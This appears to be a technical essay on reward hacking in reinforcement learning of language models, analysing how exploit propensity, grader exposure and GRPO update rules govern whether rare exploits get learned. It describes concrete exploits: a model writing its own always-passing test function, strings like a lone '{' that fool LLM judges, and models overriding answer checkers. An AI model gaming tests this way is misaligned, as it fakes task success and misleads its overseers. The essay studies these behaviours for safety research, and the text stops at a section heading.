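# Exploration limits on how close reinforcement learning gets to proxy-optimal behavior

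## The proxy optimum and how reinforcement learning moves a policy

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system produces some behavior, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring behavior more probable. Developers of large language models use this method after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and conversation. The score usually captures only part of what the developers want, so much of the writing on AI safety is about what a system would do if it earned the highest score available. Training does not necessarily produce such a system, because it strengthens only behavior that occurs during training. Exploration refers to how much varied behavior occurs, and limits on it are one reason trained systems can stop well short of the maximum score.

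### A coding model and its tests

A policy is a trained model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. A rollout is one complete response or episode sampled from the policy during training. For example, a coding model receives a programming problem and writes a program, and a set of tests checks it. The program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. This score is the proxy reward, which is what training uses. The intended objective is what the developers want from the policy, here a program that solves the problem, and passing the tests is an imperfect measure of it.

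Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a real version of this example from 992 LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises with known answers. The prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but never showed that function. A model could therefore write its own run_tests(), and the grader would run the model's version. A response earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the hidden tests or the model-written ones, so full marks of 3.5 went to a correct solution and to a worthless program with a test function that always passes. The second response is an exploit, meaning behavior that earns high proxy reward without meeting the intended objective. Learning or using an exploit is reward hacking. (Deng and colleagues count slightly more than this as hacking: a correct program also gets the label if its test function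 would have let a placeholder through.)

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version was that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. By contrast, a model that overwrites its tests can do so on any new problem, and it really has improved as measured by the proxy reward.

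### Two ways of being far from the optimum

Write r(x, y) for the proxy reward of response y to problem x. The expected proxy reward of a policy π is its average over the training problems and over the policy's own responses:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training problems and y drawn from π

The proxy-optimal policy, or proxy optimum, is the policy with the highest possible value:

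π* = argmax J(π), taken over all policies

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the proxy-optimal policy the same way and adds the usual warning that such a policy may do well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward. The definition does not involve a starting model, a training algorithm or a number of samples. It covers every rule that could assign probabilities to responses, including rules that no training run will approach.

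There can also be more than one optimum. Under the grader that Deng and colleagues built, a policy that solves every problem correctly and one that habitually overwrites the tests both earn 3.5. To separate them in the simpler example with rewards of 0 and 1, suppose that the tests time out at random on 2% of correct programs but never when overwritten, and that only one text overwrites them. A policy that solves every problem honestly then scores 0.98 and the exploit scores 1.00, so the proxy optimum uses the exploit every time.

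A policy's distance from the optimum can be measured first by its shortfall, J(π*) − J(π), which is 0.02 for the honest policy. The second measure is the difference in behavior, and by this measure the honest policy is as far from the optimum as possible because the two have no rollouts in common. A third policy, which overwrites the tests half the time and otherwise writes broken programs, has a larger shortfall than the honest policy but is closer to the optimum in behavior.

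| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Shortfall | Overlap with the optimum's rollouts | Problems actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem honestly | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0% | 100% |
| Overwrites tests half the time, otherwise fails | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| Always overwrites tests (the proxy optimum) | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The half-exploiting policy has 25 times the shortfall of the honest one, but it behaves much more like the optimal policy. Calling a trained policy "close to optimal" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it has a small shortfall or behaves like the optimal policy. For safety, similarity in behavior usually matters more.

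The shortfall in score is also easier to observe than the policy's behavior. When the maximum score is known, as with the 3.5 points above, anyone can calculate the shortfall from the training log. The maximum is typically unknown when the grader is a learned model. Behavior can't be determined from the log, because an average score of 0.98 could equally come from the honest policy or from a policy that overwrites the tests in 98 of 100 rollouts and fails in the other two. To tell them apart, a person or a detector has to read the rollouts.

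### One training step on eight rollouts

Most recent experiments on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout relative to the others sampled for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative that takes less compute than an older algorithm, which needed a second large network to estimate expected rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO to train a reasoning model, and the reward-hacking experiments of late 2026 still used it.

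Suppose the coding model gets one problem and samples eight programs. Two solve it, one overwrites the tests, and five fail. The grader returns three ones and five zeros. GRPO subtracts the group mean, 0.375, which leaves +0.625 for each rewarded rollout and −0.375 for each failure. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.518. The result is the advantage of each rollout:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

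The three rewarded rollouts each get an advantage of +1.21 and the five failures each get −0.72. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, raising the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollouts with positive advantage and lowering it in the others. A clipping rule keeps the step small by removing the incentive to push a token's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by more than a set factor. The calculation doesn't distinguish the exploit from the two honest solutions, because all three had reward 1 and therefore get the same advantage.

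A rewarded rollout pushes the policy harder when fewer of the other rollouts in its group earned the reward. For groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of a rewarded rollout as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that earned the reward.

| Group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
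|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 solutions, 1 exploit, 5 failures | 0.375 | 0.518 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| 1 exploit, 7 failures | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 7 solutions, 1 exploit | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 8 failures | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

An exploit that is the only success in its group gets about twice the push it would get beside two honest solutions. Part of that difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this step for giving extra weight to questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The lone exploit would then get 0.875, compared with 0.625 in the mixed group, a much smaller difference. The drawback, as Lambert points out, is that the extra weight also helps a model learn from hard problems that only one sample solved.

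The groups in the last two rows of the table contribute no learning signal, because every rollout in a group earns the same reward and so every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) associates this weakness with tasks that are too easy or too hard and with policies whose outputs have lost variety. The group of eight failures is the important case here. A one-line change to the code would earn full marks, but no rollout in the group included it, so it has no effect on the update.

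### Responses that nobody sampled

A tabular policy stores one adjustable number (a logit) for each possible response and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. At the start of a GRPO update, ignoring length corrections, the gradient for the logit of response y is proportional to the sum of the advantages of the rollouts equal to y, minus the probability of y times the sum of all advantages. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the second term vanishes. For an unsampled response the first term is also zero, so its logit does not change. Its probability can still change, because probabilities must add up to one, but all unsampled responses' probabilities change by the same factor, so none gains on another. A tabular policy can therefore train indefinitely without learning an exploit it never samples.

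Unlike the entries in a table, a language model's responses share the same weights, so an update that makes one program more likely also changes the probabilities of similar programs, on the same problem and on others. Reward can favor one unsampled response over another only through this generalization. In *SimHack*, the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their training runs includes a term for how outcomes on one prompt alter behavior on the rest. The prompts with the largest estimated effect were ones whose sampled programs took shortcuts or hard-coded a few answers. This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because *SimHack* infers the influence from a fitted model.

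*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested carry-over more directly. Its training environment rewarded models for overriding the code that checked their answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the trained models used a different exploit, writing programs fitted to the visible tests. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate of this behavior rose from 0.04 before training to 0.41 after it. Some of that rise came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated example responses before reinforcement learning began, so reward does not explain all of it. Such generalization still starts from behavior that was sampled and rewarded, and how far it spreads depends on which responses the model's weights treat as similar.

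### Measuring movement and variety

Two further quantities describe where a policy is during training. The first compares it with the reference policy, meaning the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, for a given problem, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If the reference policy writes the overwriting program once in 100 rollouts and the trained policy writes it every time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the reference policy solves the problem in half its rollouts and the trained policy always solves it, with the relative frequencies of the different correct programs unchanged, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

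KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but it is a poor measure of how thoroughly the policy has been optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning on GPT-3 models with picking the best of n samples, and found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence for comparable optimization. Lambert's September 2026 edition still reports the same contrast. Gao and colleagues explained that such mismatches are to be expected because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases the divergence without raising the score, and because a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

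The second quantity is entropy, −Σ π(y) · ln π(y), which measures how varied a policy's outputs are. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over eight programs has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1 nats. One that always writes the same program has an entropy of zero, whether that program is honest or an exploit. Entropy helps predict whether a group of eight rollouts will contain anything new.

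### Why training may stop short

Three things limit how close a trained policy gets to its proxy optimum. First, an exploit can be reinforced directly only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it. Lyu and colleagues call the product of these two conditions exposure. Second, many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the objective, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. Third, training ends after a finite number of rollouts. The run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, ended after 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, about 5.3 million in all, and each run by Lyu and colleagues ended after 76,800 rollouts.

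These limits matter for predicting what a trained policy will do. If the policy can be treated as its proxy optimum, the reward function alone is enough to predict its behavior, which will be whatever scores highest. Otherwise, the prediction also requires knowing the starting model, the sampling and the length of training. Formal definitions of reward hacking differ on whether to treat the two as equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, and call it hackable if the proxy optimum does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses that definition to rule out hackability by proving that the optimum is no worse than the reference policy. But the definition covers only the optimum. A policy that stops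 short of it can do worse than the reference policy even when the optimum does not, or do acceptably even when the optimum is terrible.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. They deliberately left the optimal policy out of this definition because reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, so nobody can assume it finds the best one, yet sudden jumps in proxy reward, accompanied by new behavior, remain possible. The definition is so strict that, once every probabilistic policy is allowed, all pairs of rewards are hackable unless one is constant or the two rank all policies identically. It is therefore little help in predicting which exploits a particular run will reach. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*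 goes further and disputes that reward describes what a trained system pursues at all. The narrower question to settle first is how often a policy has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

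## Why an exploit must be sampled before it can be learned

The propensity of an exploit is the probability that a given policy produces it in one rollout. Call it p. One rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, so N independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing it at least once is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the probability p that a rollout contains the exploit is one in a million, and training lasts for 76,800 rollouts, the length of each run by Lyu and colleagues (300 steps of 256 rollouts). The chance of sampling the exploit at least once is then about 7%, however much reward it would earn. A 95% chance requires N = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) rollouts, which is about 3/p when p is small. Here that is about three million rollouts, or 39 runs of this length.

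| Propensity | Expected sightings in 76,800 rollouts | Chance of at least one | Chance in 5.3 million rollouts (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.077 | 7.4% | 99.5% | 3 million |
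| 1 in 100 million | 0.0008 | 0.08% | 5.2% | 300 million |

The chance of discovery depends on how p compares with 1/N. It is 63% when the two are equal, almost 100% when p is ten times higher, and about 10% when p is ten times lower. Asking whether an exploit is possible at all is much less useful, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of tokens some positive probability.

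The formula treats p as constant, but p drifts during a real run. Rewarding honest solutions tends to take probability away from everything else, including the exploit, while carry-over from a related exploit can add some back. The starting value of p therefore predicts the early part of a run better than the rest. Propensity also differs between prompts, but as long as all the values are small, only their average over the sampled prompts matters.

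### When a sighting produces an update

A GRPO group with identical rewards gives no learning signal, so sampling an exploit changes the policy only if another rollout in the group earns a different reward. If a share q of the policy's rollouts on a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a group of eight contains both outcomes with probability 1 − q^8 − (1 − q)^8. This is 99% when q is one half, 57% when q is 10%, and 0.8% when q is one in 1,000. On a problem that the policy can't solve honestly, the exploit may be the only source of reward. If the exploit then appears in only one in 1,000 rollouts, more than 99 groups in 100 give no learning signal, even if the grader accepts the exploit every time. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither GRPO nor PPO (the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies) makes any progress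 if the starting model almost never samples a rewarded response.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to raise or suppress the probability of one exact line from a film, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for producing it. They measured how often each model produced the line in 10,000 samples before reinforcement learning and 10,000 after.

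| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Raised by fine-tuning: before | Raised by fine-tuning: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four models with the line suppressed started and finished at 0.00%. A count of zero in 10,000 samples shows only that the propensity is probably below 0.03%, so these runs show that the models didn't learn the line within their budget, not that they couldn't learn it. The two smallest unmodified models are more informative because both produced the line occasionally, yet neither came close to producing it reliably. Clay and colleagues describe the Qwen3-1.7B run as a complete failure, although its rate rose about twentyfold.

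The limit is weaker when the grader gives partial credit. With a reward for coming close to the line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 4% of samples, all-or-nothing reward raised the rate to 10%, while credit for each of five intermediate results raised it to 92%. The policy still had to sample something that earned extra reward, but a partial step was enough. Many exploits have no partial steps that earn extra reward. In the coding example, a program that almost overwrites the tests earns no more than one with no code for overwriting them.

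Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides good evidence that a starting rate of one in 600 offers little protection against an exploit, but it did not test anything much rarer. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories, with a hidden part of the reward depending on whether a chosen word appeared. "Tuesday" occurred in 0.16% of stories about an ancient forest at the start and in nearly 48% by step 100. Prime Intellect concluded that rare exploits are only slow and that there is no safe rarity threshold, which seems to conflict with the need to sample an exploit first. But 100 steps of 128 rollouts make 12,800 stories, and a word with that starting rate would turn up about 20 times even if training had not made it more common. An exploit with a propensity of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in such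 a run.

### Exposure and which loophole comes first

Exposure is propensity multiplied by the chance that the grader rewards the exploit. Multiplying exposure by the number of rollouts per step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. If an exploit appears in 2% of rollouts and the grader rewards it half the time, its exposure is 0.01, and a step of 256 rollouts will contain 2.56 rewarded exploits on average.

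Lyu and colleagues tested whether this number, measured before training, predicts which loophole a policy exploits first. Their grader was another language model, called a judge, which compared each answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some judges accept a lone "{" as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 families of these patterns on seven judges. For each pairing, they measured a false-positive rate, the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted the pattern as correct. One judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and another on 13%, while the most robust accepted no pattern on more than 0.4%.

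The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever produced the patterns by itself, so the experimenters set its propensities by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with patterns. They call this seeding. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one starting policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for a third, which kept propensity independent of the false-positive rate. They then sampled each starting policy to measure its actual propensities and recorded all the exposures before training.

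There were 36 main GRPO runs. Twenty-four covered four judges on both hard and easy problems, with three seeds for each combination. Nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three started from an unseeded policy. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

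| Score known before training | Runs in which the first exploited pattern had the highest score (of 12) | AUROC (24 runs with the four main judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues reversed the sign for accuracy because they assumed that policies would exploit accurate judges less. Accuracy's AUROC is below 0.5, which means the relationship ran slightly in the opposite direction. The false-positive rate alone separates exploited from unexploited patterns nearly as well as exposure does. Exposure's advantage is clearest in predicting which pattern is exploited first. In five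 of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

No pattern with an exposure below 0.0075, or 1.92 expected rewarded exploits per step, met the criterion in the main runs. Exceeding that level was not sufficient, since some patterns on easy problems did not increase despite an expected 9.4 rewarded exploits per step. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven had exploitation only on the hard set, and none had it only on the easy set.

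Group normalization is the likely reason. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, so a rewarded exploit usually shared its group with other rewarded rollouts and got an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. On hard problems they accepted 19% to 23%, and the advantage was 1.7 to 2.0. A pattern that the judge accepts less often than the policy's average response becomes less likely, because its advantage is negative on average. A score that takes this into account, p(f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), where f is the false-positive rate and q is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy, raised the AUROC to 0.993. The comparison between easy and hard problems is imperfect because the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources.

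In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a patch by using a fixed rule to reject one pattern. They chose cases where exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners, and recorded the predictions beforehand. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate in none. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate left the winner unchanged both times. Blocking the original winner moved exploitation to another pattern and delayed it by only 10 and 20 steps. The one miss fits the group explanation because the pattern predicted by exposure never grew, and its false-positive rate was 30%, barely above the 26% rate at which the judge accepted ordinary responses.

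The unseeded results are the most important for judging how far policies stay from the proxy optimum. Of 174,760 responses from the original model, only 19 fell into any of the 14 families, about one in 9,200. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded only about 0.03 exploits per step, some 70 times below the lowest rate at which exploitation occurred. None of the three unseeded runs had any exploitation. Another unseeded run, against one of the most vulnerable judges, had none either, although five of its 76,800 rollouts matched a pattern, so the policy sampled the loopholes without learning them. In the seeded runs, the winning patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before they met the criterion, and reinforcement sped up the later ones. The sampling formula therefore gives the minimum amount of sampling needed to learn an exploit, and the full amount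 can be hundreds of times higher.

These experiments used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 300 training steps, mathematics problems with integer answers, and patterns that were already known. A larger policy might find loopholes that nobody has written a detector for. The seeding in the main runs was also heavy, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six smaller runs seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% in total, and exposure again predicted the winning pattern every time. The experiments provide strong evidence about how propensity and the grader combine, but only weak evidence about how often a policy would start training with a high propensity without seeding.

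*Countdown-Code* shows that ordinary training data can accidentally make a model more likely to cheat. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Several of these models then learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so almost entirely by overriding the test file, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without such examples, changed the target number to one it could reach.

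Propensity is a less reliable predictor across different policies or training setups. In 325 runs, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach onset, the point where half its rollouts were hacks, and that repeating the same setup gave different onsets. This doesn't contradict the exposure result, which compares patterns competing within one run under the same learning rate and prompts. Sampling more rollouts per prompt, within the 16 to 64 they used, could still make onset earlier. An exploit with a propensity of 1% appears in 15% of groups of 16 rollouts and in 47% of groups of 64.

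### Estimating propensities too small to count

Auditing exposure requires measuring propensity, and direct counting takes many samples when the propensity is low. If n samples contain no exploit, the propensity is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each starting policy and problem set, which could rule out propensities above 0.075%. That was enough for their short runs. To rule out propensities above one in a million, an auditor would need about three million samples, more than many training runs contain.

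Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate rare events with fewer samples. The idea is to sample from a different distribution in which the event is common, then weight each success by how much less probable it is under the original one. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, applied it to reasoning models by supplying the opening words of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. The estimated exploit rate over a set of problems T is

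p̂ = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/m_t) Σ_i E_t(x_i) · p_n(y_i | t) / q_n(y_i | t)

Here m_t is the number of attempts at problem t, y_i is an opening of n words, and x_i is the completion that followed it. E_t(x_i) is 1 if the completion exploits the problem and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the opening's probability under the studied model, p_n, divided by its probability under the model that proposed it, q_n. If the proposing model writes an opening once in ten attempts and the studied model would write it once in ten million, a successful exploit after that opening counts as one millionth of a success.

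The method depends on finding openings that lead to exploits and that the studied model might plausibly write. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploitative solutions without any reasoning, then had the copy generate its own reasoning. Because fine-tuning had not directly changed how the copy reasons, its openings remained fairly natural for the original model. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or taken from a fine-tuned Qwen model worked less well.

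EleutherAI ran the test on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, using coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers. It taught the model to exploit the flaws through supervised fine-tuning, which is more predictable than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had seen little hacking from reinforcement learning in its experiments for *Investigating reward hacking*. At successive checkpoints, it compared the estimates with exploit rates counted from ordinary samples.

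| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The estimates for the first three checkpoints are too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. Later estimates come closer, but by then exploits are common enough to count directly, and some of the estimates exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. At checkpoint 1, the estimate implies about 0.0002 exploits in a run of 76,800 rollouts, while the measured rate implies about 22. An auditor relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the policy will almost certainly never find an exploit.

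The formula is unbiased in principle, but in practice it misses whatever the proposed openings leave out. EleutherAI traced the error to how the early exploits arose. Its openings contained reasoning about cheating, but 62.5% of the 56 exploits it examined from checkpoint 15 had no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. In those cases, the model appeared to have reasoned about the problem normally and happened to write code that fooled the checker. By checkpoint 44, deliberate exploits had become common, and only 17% of exploits lacked such words.

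A policy can sample its first exploit without planning to cheat, so an estimate of how often it plans to cheat can be far below its real propensity to exploit. The method may do better on complicated exploits, which are harder to write by accident. For four such types, EleutherAI counted no exploits before checkpoint 25, where the estimate was 0.08% and the measured rate was 0.10%. This is weak evidence, because the estimates for other types were also converging by then.

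The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over just the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later passed a 10% rate from those that didn't. But the task was easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the result inconclusive until someone repeats it in real reinforcement learning runs.

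### How well the starting policy covers good responses

The sampling formula concerns one exploit and one simple way of searching. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the cost. Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient,

C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

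where π_ref is the reference policy and π* is the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a KL penalty. If π* writes a certain program half the time and the reference policy writes it once in a million rollouts, C is at least 500,000. Informally, C is the number of responses one has to draw from the reference policy before a high reward turns up by chance.

Ordinary training generates and scores responses together, but the theory counts the two steps separately. An algorithm that samples only from its current policy needs a number of scored responses that grows with C, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty. Active exploration, which searches for responses unlike those already scored, can need far fewer. In the setting studied here, the number of scores it needs doesn't depend on C.

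The cost of generating responses does not go away. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples on the order of

min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

where β is the weight of the KL penalty, d is the number of features that describe a response, and rewards range up to 1. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm can try parameter settings blindly until one happens to favor that response, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Otherwise it has to draw about C responses from the reference policy and wait for the hidden one to appear. Foster and colleagues also constructed an algorithm whose sampling cost is polynomial in C, so good coverage is enough for efficient learning as well as necessary in the worst case.

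The theorem covers policies that reweight the reference policy using a fixed set of features, roughly a language model with every layer frozen except the last. A real training run also changes the features, and rewarding one kind of response may affect other kinds in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The bound is also for the worst case, so some problems can be easier, such as those where partial credit leads toward the hidden response.

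C depends only on the worst-covered response, so it can be pessimistic. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict measure, the share of a good policy's responses that the starting model produces at most 1/N times as often. Suppose a good policy solves problems honestly 90% of the time and uses an exploit the other 10%. The starting model writes each honest solution one-twentieth as often as the good policy does, and the exploit once in a million rollouts. C is then 100,000, but for N = 1,000 only 10% of the good policy's responses are poorly covered. The paper proves that a small share is necessary and sufficient for success when a system draws N responses and keeps the best. For GRPO, it says only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that the question is less well understood.

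Both theories count any high-reward response as good, whether honest or an exploit, and both measure success by reward. The reward a policy loses by never sampling a rare exploit therefore depends on which other responses earn reward. In the earlier coding example, the honest policy never samples the exploit and has a shortfall of only 0.02, but on problems too hard to solve honestly, the shortfall is close to 1.

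## How a sampled exploit spreads, and how many training steps it takes

When an exploit earns reward, the update makes it slightly more common, so later groups contain more of it and later updates reinforce it more strongly. The time a rare exploit takes to dominate depends on its starting propensity and on the update rule, and it differs by a factor of tens of thousands between two standard rules.

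### Two growth laws

Suppose the policy uses the exploit with probability p and an alternative, such as honest programming, with probability 1 − p. A single adjustable logit θ determines p, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Let D be the exploit's expected reward minus the alternative's. The policy's expected reward is then a constant plus Dp. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the gradient of expected reward is Dp(1 − p).

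The plain policy gradient moves θ at exactly this rate. Because p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as θ, the factor enters twice:

dθ/dt = D p(1 − p)

dp/dt = D p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p reflects sampling, since a behavior in one rollout per million supplies one millionth of the evidence. The other reflects the logit scale, where adding 1 to θ multiplies a small probability by about 2.7 and so adds very little to a tiny one. Integrating from p to one half gives the time for the exploit to reach half of all rollouts:

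T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / D, or about 1/(Dp) when p is small

The natural gradient corrects for the logit scale. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter changes the policy's probabilities and here equals p(1 − p). The logit then rises at the constant rate D:

dp/dt = D p(1 − p)

T = ln((1 − p)/p) / D, or about ln(1/p)/D when p is small

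This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the population average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derived the link between natural gradients and this equation for softmax policies.

For p = one in a million and D = 1, the plain gradient takes about 1,000,000 time units and the natural gradient about 14. The number of training steps is T divided by the learning rate, and the two methods suit different learning rates, so the ratio of these times is not the ratio of training steps. It is more useful to compare how the time grows as the exploit gets rarer. Making an exploit ten times rarer multiplies the time by ten under the plain gradient but adds only 2.3/D under the natural gradient.

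The two laws also differ as p approaches 1. Under the plain gradient, the remaining shortfall, D(1 − p), shrinks roughly as 1/t, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. A policy can therefore use an exploit in nearly every rollout and still approach the proxy optimum very slowly. Under the natural gradient, the shortfall shrinks exponentially.

Neither law can create a behavior from nothing, because dp/dt is zero when p is zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same limit in its equations for training with noisy rewards. Both laws also use expected gradients, which reinforce the exploit continuously even when no rollout has contained it. In a real run with 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a propensity of one in a million first appears after about 3,900 steps on average. Until then, neither rule directly reinforces it.

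### Where GRPO falls between them

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that for rewards of 0 or 1, the advantage formula determines which function of the success probability p training maximizes. The plain policy gradient maximizes p. GRPO, with very large groups, maximizes 2 arcsin(√p), because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by the variance instead would maximize the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

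If the exploit earns 1 and the alternative earns 0, each of these choices gives a growth law for the exploit's probability p. Under GRPO, the law is dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^1.5, and the time to grow from a small starting probability p to one half is about 2/√p. Dividing by the variance gives exactly the natural-gradient law.

Groups are small in practice, which makes GRPO behave more like the plain gradient. When p is far below one in eight, a group of eight rarely contains more than one exploit, and that exploit's advantage is 2.47 however small p is. Growth is then about 2.47p², which has the same form as under the plain gradient but a larger constant.

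| Update rule | Time from 1 in 1,000 to one half | Time from 1 in a million to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1,013 | 1,000,027 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | about 410 | about 404,000 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 63 | 2,000 |
| Natural gradient | 6.9 | 13.8 |

For very rare exploits, ordinary GRPO should therefore behave much like the plain gradient. Lyu and colleagues measured onsets that fit this prediction, falling roughly in inverse proportion to exposure. The fit is only approximate, partly because training runs commonly use the Adam optimizer or a variant. Adam rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient may not produce an equally small update.

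### Slow learning with exact gradients

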